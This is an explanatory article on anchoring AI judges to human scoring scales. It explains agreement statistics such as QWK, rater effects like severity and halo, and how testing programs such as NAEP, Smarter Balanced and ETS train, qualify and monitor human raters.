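# Anchoring AI judges to human scoring scales with scored examples and rater training methods

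## What it means for a judge to score on a human scale

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score a response, such as a student's essay, a translation or another model's answer. Research papers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autorater". Anchoring an AI judge means matching its scores to the scale that human raters already use, so that a 4 from the model stands for the same quality as a 4 from a trained person. Testing organizations have long had this problem with people, who do not naturally agree on what a 4 is. They deal with it through scored examples, practice rounds, qualifying tests and continual checks. Most of these practices have an obvious counterpart for a language model, but the evidence on whether the counterparts work is mostly agreement statistics, which are easy to misread.

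AI judges are mainly used to mark student work, to check human markers and to evaluate other AI models. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not accept AI as the sole means of awarding marks, and the European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call AI judges the dominant way of evaluating language models. The practice has spread to specialist fields such as healthcare, where judges agreed with experts on between 66% and 96% of verdicts across 13 studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

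The third use is producing better answers. In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses this method to test models that score reasoning steps. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so any fault in the judge's scale can affect what the model learns.

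A human scale starts from a rubric, which sets out the written criteria and describes each score level. Phrases like "adequate organization" leave a good deal to interpretation, so testing organizations add exemplars (also called anchor papers), which are real responses shown to raters to illustrate particular scores. A panel of experts agrees on a score for each exemplar, and everyone then treats this consensus score as correct.

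### Order, level and spread

A judge can match human scores in order, level and spread, and matching one does not guarantee matching the others. The order matches when responses that humans scored higher also get higher scores from the judge. The level matches when the judge's average score equals the human average. The spread matches when the judge's scores vary as widely around their average as the human scores do around theirs.

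Whether a judge needs to match human scores or only put answers in the same order depends on how its scores are used. The right order is enough to pick the best of ten answers, but deciding whether a student passes requires the right score.

Suppose human markers gave five essays 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. Judge A marks every essay 4 points lower. Judge B gives the human marks in reverse order. Yeadon and colleagues use this case to show that a marker can reproduce the human average and spread exactly while ranking the work backwards. Judge C gives every essay 16.

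| | Marks | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | | | |
| Judge A (4 marks low) | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Judge B (reversed) | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Judge C (16 for all) | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's marks and the human marks. For judge C the distances are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, which average 2.4. This is the smallest error of the three judges, so anyone choosing by mean absolute error alone would choose C, even though C always gives the same mark. Its error is smallest because that mark is in the middle of the human marks.

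Spearman correlation replaces each mark with its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Judge C has no ranking to compare, so the formula divides by zero. Judge A gets a perfect 1 because subtracting 4 from every mark doesn't change the ranks. Level and spread don't affect Spearman. Pearson correlation, which uses the marks themselves, is also unaffected by a constant offset, as Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*. In practice, the differences in level can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found twelve judges whose correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56 but whose average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

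An offset can also change results near a cutoff, such as a pass mark. If the pass mark is 12, the human markers pass all five writers, but judge A fails two of them. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports pass/fail agreement separately.

QWK, or quadratic weighted kappa, is the statistic that studies of AI essay scoring report most often, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement one would expect by chance, and it counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. In the notation of *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020), a paper on marking short answers automatically:

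QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here N is the number of possible scores, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of responses to which the human gave i and the judge gave j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the same two sets of scores were paired at random. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so a 4-mark disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a 1-mark one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

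The factor (N − 1)² cancels, so the calculation needs only the average squared gaps. Judge A is always 4 marks off, so its average squared gap is 16. Under random pairing it would be 32, which gives 1 − 16/32 = 0.5. Judge B's two figures are 32 and 16, which gives −1. Judge C's are both 8, which gives 0.

A little algebra turns the same formula into one that shows where order, level and spread come in:

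QWK = 2 × covariance / (human variance + judge variance + (human mean − judge mean)²)

QWK reflects order mainly through the covariance, which is positive when the two sets of marks rise together. It reflects level through the squared difference between the means, and spread through the variances. QWK is attractive because it responds to all three faults, but a single QWK value doesn't show which fault is present. For example, a judge that orders the essays correctly but spaces its marks too closely, at 15, 15.5, 16, 16.5 and 17, has a QWK of 0.47. That is almost the same as judge A's, although judge A needs 4 marks added to every score and this judge needs its scores spread out.

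QWK also depends on which responses are in the sample. Suppose the five human marks are 4, 10, 16, 22 and 28, and judge A again subtracts 4 from each. QWK rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because a 4-mark error is now small relative to the differences in quality between the essays. On the conventional labels listed in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), the same judge moves from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation, notes that when scores are noisy, a narrow range of scores also lowers correlations, even where raters agree closely. Yannakoudakis and Cummins found that, of the agreement measures they tested, QWK was the most sensitive to the number of points on the scale, and they recommended against using kappa to compare systems across datasets. That advice seems right, and it applies to much of the published literature on AI judges.

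The percentage of identical verdicts, the crudest measure, has the same flaw as mean absolute error. If only 10% of responses meet some criterion, a judge that always answers "not met", the yes/no equivalent of judge C, is right 90% of the time. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of QWK for unordered verdicts, is 0 for that judge. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues estimate that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The raw percentage excludes pairs that the humans called a tie, which probably explains part of the gap.

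This does not make any one statistic the correct one. Readers can usually work out what is wrong with a judge from the rank correlation plus the averages and standard deviations of the judge's and the human scores, but not from QWK alone.

### Rater effects

Research on human raters names several habits behind such patterns. Severity is a rater's tendency to score consistently lower than a reference, such as other raters or expert scores. Eckes and Jin (2021) describe it as generally considered the most pervasive and harmful of these effects. Leniency is the opposite tendency. Halo is the tendency to give similar scores on criteria that should be distinct, such as organization and language use, for instance because one general impression influences them all. *Rater misbehavior*, a guide from Winsteps, which makes rating-analysis software, defines central tendency as the habit of awarding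 scores in the middle of the scale. Drift is a change in how a rater scores over time. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) covers this effect.

Severity is an error in the overall level of a judge's scores, and it is judge A's only error. Central tendency is an error in their spread, and judge C is an extreme case. Drift is a change over time, so a correction worked out in May may be wrong by June. Halo is harder to detect because a total score can be right even when the scores for individual criteria carry little separate information. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish illusory halo, which comes from the rater, from true halo, which comes from real overlap between what the criteria describe and is not an error.

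### How human disagreement limits the evidence

A human score is better thought of as the quality of the response plus the rater's error, which the calculations so far ignored. Reliability is the share of the variation in human scores that does not come from this error, and one can estimate it from how well two raters of the same kind agree. If the human scores have reliability R, even a judge that scored the true quality of every response without error would correlate with them at only √R.

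In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculates the ceiling on a judge's correlation with human scores for SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts rated. For coherence, the reliability of a single expert was 0.56. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), which is 0.79 for three experts. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so it is 0.89 against the three-expert average and about 0.75 against one expert. A judge that correlates at 0.7 with a single rater may therefore be close to the highest score the data allow.

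Agreement among human raters, which limits how closely a judge can match their scores, varies enormously between tasks. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so inconsistency among them could hardly explain a judge's disagreement with their scores. The five markers whose physics essay marks Yeadon and colleagues compared had an average rank correlation of 0.054, which is close to no shared ranking. How closely a judge agrees with such marks therefore cannot show whether it recognizes good essays.

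Averaging human scores helps, but it can lead to unfair comparisons. *M-GATE* reports a correlation of 0.78 between the mean of three AI judges and the mean of three humans, and describes this as at least as high as the 0.71 between individual humans. But averaging removes noise from both means, and by the formula above, two panels of three such humans should correlate at about 0.88. The correlation between one judge and one human was only about 0.65. Compared like for like, the judges agree with humans somewhat less than humans agree with each other.

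He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, propose a fairer baseline. They take each human out of the panel in turn, measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others, and compare the judge's agreement with that level. The best judges from three earlier software engineering studies all scored below this human baseline overall. The humans also often disagreed with each other. When six raters scored how well a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change) describes the change, they all gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages.

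In the same study, GPT-4-turbo appeared to outperform the human raters at judging the content of code summaries on which those raters disagreed. He and colleagues then put a human in the judge's place, left that person's ratings out when picking the disputed summaries, and found the same apparent advantage. This happens because picking items on which certain raters disagreed lowers those raters' agreement, so anyone outside the group looks better by comparison.

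A statistic can also correct for error in the human scores. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) does this by estimating how much of the variation in students' true scores the judge's scores account for. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends it as a complement to QWK, which penalizes the judge for every difference from the human score, even when the human was wrong. PRMSE requires more than one human score for at least some responses, which many datasets do not have.

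### Agreement and validity

Reliable scores can still be invalid, meaning that they do not reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. A group of raters can agree closely because they share a mistake. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed while showing leniency and halo. The danger is greater with a machine, whose errors tend to repeat. *Beyond correlation* (2024) notes that common agreement measures correct for chance agreement but are not designed to detect systematic error.

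SummEval is an unusually clear example because five crowdworkers rated the same summaries as the three experts, with the same instructions. Both groups were reliable by the usual standards, but their ratings were almost unrelated. Narayanan compared one judge with both groups and found that its correlation, averaged over four criteria, was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not clicking at random, since each one's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at about 0.62. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did, so the judge was not too weak for the task.

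It is unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Their ratings varied with the news article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' ratings differed between systems. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also saw one another's scores before a second round. These results come from a single dataset, and Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right.

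The result matters for anchoring because exemplars and consensus scores reflect the standards of whoever set them. A judge fitted perfectly to the crowd's scores would have passed any test of agreement with that crowd, but would have been almost useless for telling which system writes better summaries.

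## How testing organizations train and check human raters

Before raters start scoring, a small group of experts decides what each score means in practice. Hundreds or thousands of raters then have to apply those decisions consistently over weeks of scoring. In programs that compare students from different years, the scores have to keep the same meaning for decades.

Three American programs have published much of how they train and check raters. California's Smarter Balanced tests cover English and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 and grade 11. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of students across the United States and follows the results over time. The testing organization ETS runs the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) sets out ETS's general rules for scoring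 essays, spoken answers and other open responses. It illustrates them with two fictitious programs, a writing test for admission to professional schools and a social studies test for schoolchildren.

### Rangefinding and consensus scores

In rangefinding, experts try the rubric on a sample of real responses to a question and agree on scores. They need real responses because students answer in ways that question writers did not foresee. NAEP first gives each new question to about 500 students. A committee of educators, subject specialists and curriculum experts then checks whether the scoring guide separates the levels of performance correctly, according to *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). The committee also oversees the choice of examples and practice papers. Scoring staff supply 200 sample responses per question for these choices, according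 to later NCES documentation.

The experts can still change the rubric at this stage. In England, senior examiners read student scripts and may adjust the mark scheme (the British term for a rubric) at a meeting that *Standardisation and awarding dates*, a guide for exam boards, calls the "pre-pre-standardisation" meeting. If the rubric changed after live scoring had begun, earlier and later responses would be scored to different standards.

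Exemplars should cover every score level and, within each level, the different ways of reaching it. McCaffrey and colleagues ask for variety in length, style and approach, and in the writers' backgrounds. Without that variety, raters may treat whatever a level's examples have in common as part of the standard, such as length if every exemplar of a 4 is long. The set should also include responses that are unusual or hard to score.

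The panel that sets the consensus scores should consist of people such as test developers or senior raters with a consistent record. The organization should document who sat on the panel and what qualified them, so that others can find out whose standard the raters are learning.

A response can prove unsuitable for testing raters even after the whole panel has accepted its score. In the fictitious writing test, staff review their test responses every quarter. They flag a response if fewer than 60% of raters give it the exact consensus score, or if at least 3% of its ratings are discrepant, which usually means two or more points from the consensus. An expert then rereads it. If the consensus score was wrong, staff replace the response. If the response sits on the border between two levels, they may move it into the training materials, where it can be explained. A borderline response is a poor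 test of accuracy because a good rater could reasonably choose either score.

### Four sets of scored responses

Staff divide the scored responses into sets and use them at different points.

| | When the rater sees it | When the rater learns the correct score | What happens after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set (exemplars) | Start of training, then as a reference | Immediately, with an explanation | Nothing, since the rater does not score it |
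| Practice set | During training | After scoring it | Feedback only |
| Qualification set | End of training | After the test, if at all | The rater cannot start live scoring |
| Validity responses | Throughout live scoring, unannounced | Not while scoring | Feedback, retraining or removal |

Raters are supposed to study the anchor and practice sets to learn the scale. A qualification set works only if the rater has not already seen its responses with their scores. Otherwise, the rater could pass by remembering the scores, and the result would not predict how well they score new work.

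Validity responses also have to look like ordinary ones, because a rater who recognizes one can take extra care over it. The California Department of Education's *Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring system that sends them out at random. Raters do not know whether they are scoring a response for the first time, giving a second score or scoring a validity response. The consortium behind the tests supplies a small set of validity responses, and the scoring contractor adds its own, which makes a rater less likely to see the same one twice.

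Feedback can also make validity responses unusable by revealing them to raters. When California's raters as a group score these responses too high or too low, leaders have the group review training responses that pose the same difficulty. With an individual rater, leaders usually go over live responses that the rater scored wrongly. Neither method requires leaders to reveal the validity responses.

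### Training and practice

Raters do not need to be teachers. The California Department of Education requires a bachelor's degree, and about two-thirds of the 2,455 people who scored in 2024–25 had never taught in schools. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* reports that most examiners in England are current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching and 10 years' examining experience. California's training therefore has to teach raters much more of the scoring standard than England's does.

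In California, a trainee essay scorer first reads the task, its source texts, the rubric and exemplar essays annotated with the reasons for their scores. The trainee then scores five essays for organization only and compares the results with the correct scores and the reasons for them. The trainee next scores five more essays for the use of evidence and another five for conventions such as grammar and spelling. After these three sets, the trainee scores a set of five on all three traits together. Training for essays can take up to five days, while training for short answers usually takes one.

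Practising one trait at a time may help raters keep the traits apart and so reduce the halo effect. But in live scoring a single rater still gives all three scores, so halo remains a risk.

Programs also limit how much a rater has to keep in mind. According to NCES, NAEP teams of 10 to 12 scorers train on one question and score every response to it before moving to the next. California sends raters batches of 5 to 10 responses to the same question.

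NAEP's system hides a student's other answers from the scorer so that one answer doesn't influence the score of another. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest limiting how many of one person's responses go to the same rater. Raters can't always score answers separately, though. In some California mathematics tasks, a later answer depends on an earlier one, and the rater has to see both to give credit for correct work that starts from a wrong number.

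Testing organizations change their training materials even when the standard is supposed to stay the same. California uses the same anchor sets every year, but each summer staff write extra materials for questions that raters scored badly. They also add examples of approaches that were missing from the original field test, such as an unexpected method that later became common for solving a mathematics problem. A rubric and a few dozen examples cannot settle every case in advance, so NAEP trainers keep notes on scoring decisions to help the next team apply the guide in the same way.

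England's exam boards follow a similar order. *Online standardisation*, a study based on observation, interviews and a survey of 12,681 examiners, divides the process into as many as three phases: familiarisation, practice and qualification.

### The qualification test

California sets trainee raters a higher pass mark on shorter score scales. Trainees must match the correct score on 90% of responses to questions scored 0–1, 80% for 0–2 and 70% for 0–4. For the 0–3 scale, the California Department of Education gives 80% in a table but 70% in the text. On every scale, trainees also fail if any of their scores is more than one point off.

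The pass marks are lower on longer scales because exact agreement is harder when there are more scores to choose from. NCES expects agreement close to 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question, but considers 60% acceptable on a complex piece of writing scored on a six-point scale. NAEP required 70% agreement on the qualifying set in its older guide, last updated in 2005, but its current standards vary with the number of score levels.

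Essay raters in California first qualify on a baseline question, which represents a grade and a type of writing, such as argument in grade 6, by passing two rounds of about ten essays. They must then pass another ten essays for each further question before scoring it. Raters of essays and of some kinds of short English answers also score an extra batch of validity responses in a practice environment before they see live work. The extra batch is sensible because ten responses give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy.

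Organizations commonly allow raters a second attempt at qualifying, according to McCaffrey and colleagues. If a rater fails again, the organization may dismiss them from the scoring session or require retraining before another try. In California, a scoring leader can go through the correct scores and the reasons for them with a trainee who has failed. This helps the trainee learn, but the same set can't then be used to retest them. The materials for short English answers therefore include two qualification sets of ten responses, which leaves an unseen set for the second attempt.

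McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that organizations also check the test itself by estimating how consistently it passes and fails the same people, and by comparing its results with raters' accuracy in later scoring. This comparison is difficult because people who fail never score live responses. The remaining raters all did fairly well on the test, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between test results and later accuracy. One solution is a study in which raters who failed also score under live conditions.

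Ricker-Pedley (2011) examined how raters' accuracy on the test relates to their accuracy in later scoring. In the study, 45 raters scored 75 responses to a retired GRE writing question, then another 100 that simulated live scoring. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second, and accuracy on longer tests correlated more strongly with later accuracy.

ETS often calls a qualification test a calibration test because it also brings raters back to the common scale. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied how often raters need to take one. Each of 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays on one of two types of question. The effect of calibration on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. They concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that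 less frequent calibration is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

The finding has limits because accuracy may have depended on the type of question, and the essays did not necessarily have the mix of scores that raters see in live work. All the raters were experienced, so the study does not show that new raters would stay accurate for as long. Cambridge International, a British exam board, is stricter and requires each examiner to pass a standardisation exercise for every exam component in every exam series, according to its *Producing assessments*.

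### Checks during live scoring

A rater's scoring may change within days of qualifying, so programs keep checking it. They use validity responses to compare the rater's scores with a panel's consensus scores. In backreading, which California calls "read-behind", a supervisor reviews responses that the rater has already scored. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that a supervisor's score is not a consensus score. In double scoring, a second rater scores the response independently, which measures consistency.

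Unlike double scoring, validity responses can reveal a mistake that both raters share, as long as the panel did not make it too. The California Department of Education therefore treats them as its main tool and describes them as a more direct measure of rating quality than agreement between raters.

| | Responses with known scores | Double scoring | Backreading | Raters per leader or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
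| ETS example: writing test | About every 20th | 5% | At least 1–2 per rater per session | 12 |
| ETS example: social studies test | Every 10th | 100% | Amount not given | 6 |
| California | 5% | 10% | Varies with the rater | More than 10 |
| NAEP | Sets from earlier years | About 5% or 25%, depending on sample size | About 5% | 10–12 |

The two ETS examples call for different amounts of monitoring because their raters work under different conditions. The writing test has an experienced, stable group that scores all year, so one leader can supervise 12 people, and it is enough for about one in every 20 responses to be a validity response. The social studies test uses human raters for only three weeks a year, so it needs closer supervision. Both programs are fictitious, so the numbers illustrate the reasoning but are not evidence that these rates work. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend experimenting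 with different monitoring plans, especially before an organization reduces its checks.

California's contractor, Measurement Incorporated, grades the accuracy of each score a rater gives a validity response as 2 for an exact match, 1 for a score one point away and 0 for anything further off. It then fits a statistical model from item response theory to these grades. The model estimates both the difficulty of each response and the accuracy of each rater, so raters do not look less accurate just because they received harder responses. The contractor updates the estimates several times a day. It also compares each rater's average with the average correct score to see whether the rater is severe or lenient.

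The raters estimated to be most accurate gain "expert" status, which they need to give second scores and which can change from day to day. Those estimated to be less accurate automatically receive extra responses to review. Leaders also read behind every rater daily at the beginning of a project, and more selectively as the raters improve.

If retraining doesn't work, the contractor can remove the rater. It then deletes the scores from the period of poor performance and has other qualified raters rescore the responses, which protects students whose work the poor rater had already scored. The system also discards the scores when two raters differ by more than one point on the same response, and has it scored again.

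English exam boards call their validity responses "seeds". Before marking starts, senior examiners select the seeds, agree on a "definitive mark" for each and set a tolerance around it, according to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018). Some boards seed individual questions and others seed whole scripts (*Marking consistency metrics*, 2016). Examiners can continue if their marks are within tolerance. Otherwise, they may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

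The education magazine Tes gives the example of a 20-mark question on which any mark from 13 to 16 counts as correct. This tolerance allows for disagreement between competent examiners about a long answer, but an examiner who always gave the lowest accepted mark would pass every seed check despite being consistently severe. To detect this, the board would have to check the examiner's average difference from the definitive marks, as California does with its correct scores.

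Even with this training and checking, rater agreement is not uniformly high. California flags a question for review when its rater agreement falls below set limits, including a QWK of 0.70. In 2024–25 it flagged 393 of 1,205 scored items (33%), according to its table, though the accompanying text gives 363. The share was 14% for mathematics, 46% for short English answers and 35% for essays. The essay figures count separate traits as well as whole essays. Most flags came from low QWK.

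Some of these flags may be due more to the statistic than to the raters. McCaffrey and colleagues note that QWK tends to be lower on short scales, and California marks its short English answers from 0 to 2. The 33% also depends on California's QWK limit, which is stricter than the 0.20 recommended by the consortium that designed the tests. Still, raters often disagree even when they are trained, monitored and working from the same exemplars.

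Scores from expert raters also train California's automated scoring engine, Project Essay Grade, which predicts human scores from measured features of the text. Each year, before the engine can do most of the scoring, it must reach a QWK of at least 0.65 with expert raters, and an average score close to theirs, on at least 500 new responses per question. Of the 650 questions whose scoring models had passed on earlier responses, 540 passed again in 2025 and 110 did not, which is a good reason not to rely on an engine's first test alone.

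### Keeping scores comparable across years

NAEP has an additional problem because it reports whether students are doing better or worse than in earlier years. If this year's scorers are slightly more lenient than earlier ones, the results will show an improvement that did not happen. Within-year checks cannot rule this out, since all the current scorers could have shifted in the same direction.

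NAEP has current scorers rescore responses from an earlier assessment, a procedure called trend scoring. Scorers have to meet the criteria on these old responses before they start on the current year's, and keep meeting them as scoring continues. Agreement between the old and new scores should be close to the agreement between raters in the earlier year. NCES allows a difference of up to 8 percent on questions with two or three score points and up to 10 percent on those with four to six.

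Agreement alone would not show whether the disagreements mostly go in one direction. For that, NCES's *t statistics* describes a test of the average change in score:

t = D / (s / √N)

Here D is the average of the new scores minus the average of the old ones, s is the standard deviation of the individual differences, and N is the number of responses with both scores. If t fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scorers had to stop until the trainer and supervisor had decided what to do. If 400 responses are rescored and s is 0.4, then s / √N is 0.02, and an average change of more than 0.03 points stops scoring. With 100 responses, the change would have to be more than 0.06 points.

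The rule is deliberately sensitive. NCES estimates that with large samples it stops scoring about 15% of the time when nothing is wrong. A false alarm usually leads to some discussion or retraining, whereas undetected drift could change a published national trend.

A change in scoring procedure can also affect agreement figures. For NAEP's 2002 writing test, raters commonly discussed difficult responses in pairs or groups, but by 2007 every rater scored alone. NCES gives this as the main reason the agreement statistics for the two years differ significantly. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

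The choice of old responses also matters. The fictitious ETS writing test rescores 2,000 of them each year, with at least 25 at every score level, and flags drift if the new average at any level is more than 0.25 points from the original score. This rule can falsely flag drift at the highest score, 5, because any rescoring error there can only lower the average. Suppose raters haven't changed, and they give an original 5 another 5 in 70% of cases and a 4 in the rest. The new average is 4.7, which is 0.3 points below the original score and triggers the flag.

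*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows by direct computation that exact agreement and the t statistic can be seriously misleading in trend studies. Reweighting the rescored responses gives each statistic the correct expected value but does not guarantee the usual sampling distribution, so a cutoff such as 1.5 may still produce more or fewer false alarms than intended. The same problem can arise when human raters check a sample of the scores produced by a scoring engine.

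## What training changes in people, and what can carry over to a model

Most research on rater training is about people rating employees' job performance. The best-supported method, frame-of-reference training, teaches raters a shared standard for each score level, then has them practise scoring and compare their scores with those of experts. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to rater error training, which warns raters about common faulty scoring patterns, such as leniency, halo and central tendency.

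*Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008) describes a typical frame-of-reference training session. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality, such as decisiveness, and discusses behaviors that illustrate different levels of it. The trainees watch a practice video and rate the person in it. The trainer then writes their ratings on a board for the group to discuss, and explains why experts gave the ratings they did. The session takes about 45 minutes. Apart from the videos, it closely resembles the training of California's essay scorers.

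Gorman randomly assigned 144 students to this training or to a control session, in which they heard the same definitions and watched a general video about appraisals. Both groups then rated four managers on five qualities. Gorman judged accuracy against ratings that three trained assessors had agreed on, using five measures. The trained students were more accurate than the control group on all five. Training accounted for 11% to 32% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the measure.

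### Teaching the standard or warning about errors

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training (an early form of frame-of-reference training), both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not affect leniency or accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

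Earlier studies that Gorman cites found that error training lowered accuracy. A likely reason is that raters learn to avoid suspicious patterns even when the patterns are real. For example, a manager may be both analytical and decisive, but a rater who has just been warned about halo may lower one of the two scores to make them differ.

*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports a more favorable result for a program that combined error training with three other kinds, including frame-of-reference training. Its trainees' ratings of an employee's main tasks were closer to the experts' ratings than those of any other group. However, the groups in the student experiment had only 15 to 19 members, and the design cannot separate the effect of error training from that of the rest of the program. The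 result suggests that error training need not do harm when raters also learn the standard.

### How much accuracy improves

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the benefit of frame-of-reference training. Both express it as an effect size:

d = (average accuracy of trained raters − average accuracy of untrained raters) / standard deviation of accuracy

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found that training improved rating accuracy with an effect size (d) of 0.83. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, found 0.50 from more than four times as many studies, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters at a d of 0.83 and about 69% at 0.50. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, Roch's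 team thought the estimates might differ because of sample size, the number of effects included and the choice of accuracy measures.

The choice of accuracy measure matters for anchoring. Roch and colleagues found that training produced one of its largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy. For each quality, this measure correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores across the people rated. A correlation doesn't change if a rater scores everyone too high or too low by the same amount, so the large gain is evidence that training helps raters put people in the right order, but not that it corrects the level of their scores.

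*Rater training*, an experiment published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts of the method separately against a stricter control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. Teaching raters about the standard made them agree more with each other, but their scores were no closer to the correct ones than the control group's.

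### Consistency improves more than severity

Studies of language tests are closer to essay scoring, and they show a similar limit. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) followed eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of an English placement test at UCLA. They scored overlapping sets of essays, from a total of 60, before and after training. At first the inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater predictable than at getting raters to give identical scores.

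Davis (2016), in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance*, had 20 experienced English teachers score 100 spoken answers from the TOEFL test before training and another 100 in each of three sessions afterwards. Training improved their agreement with one another and with established reference scores. Severity changed little, according to Davis's dissertation on the same raters, *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*. The teachers' severity was already at a standard typical of working language tests, so training had less to correct. Eckes cites research in which differences in severity persisted within groups of raters for three years.

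Training can quickly reduce some kinds of bias. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings of English learners. The raters' backgrounds and attitudes, especially whether they were native speakers, accounted for about 20% of the variation in their scores. A short online course greatly reduced this influence among a subsample of unusually severe and lenient raters.

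Training helps less in real examinations than the laboratory figures suggest. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of examiners who watch medical and other health students treat patients or actors. Some studies found modest improvements in accuracy or reliability, while others found little change or only harsher marking. In one 1980 study from the review, some of the 18 examiners had a half-hour session and others had a further two hours of group discussion. When everyone rescored the same videos two months later, neither kind of training had significantly improved agreement. Studies that did find a benefit found it most clearly for borderline performances, where a small change in score can decide whether a student passes.

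Gorman's published averages show that training can make individual raters more accurate without improving the group's severity. Across 20 scores (four managers rated on five qualities), the gap between a group's average rating and the experts' rating averaged 0.31 points for the trained group and 0.30 for the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. But trained students differed less from each other: the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.70, against 1.02 in the control group. Individual students became more accurate because fewer of them were far from the group average.

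### The argument for using the same materials with a model

The case for giving an AI judge the materials that train people can be put in four steps:

- Training makes people's scores more accurate by giving them a shared standard.
- Exemplars and feedback convey that standard.
- A language model can take up a standard from the same exemplars and feedback.
- Therefore, the same materials should bring a model's scores closer to human ones.

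**Does a shared standard explain the improvement?** Gorman tested whether trainees adopt the experts' view of performance. Before and after the session, students rated how similar the behaviors in each of 105 pairs were, and Gorman measured how well each student's pattern of answers fitted the experts' pattern. The fit rose from 0.87 to 0.90 (out of 1) with training and stayed at 0.87 without it, so the trained students moved toward the experts' view, but only slightly.

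However, sharing the experts' view did little to predict who would score accurately. Gorman had also given the students a short quiz on which behavior belongs to which quality. Beyond what the quiz results explained, the fit with the experts explained 3% and 5% of the variation on two accuracy measures. It explained about 1% on the other three, which was not statistically significant. Either the similarity test is a crude measure of a shared standard, or something else, such as practice, explains much of raters' accuracy.

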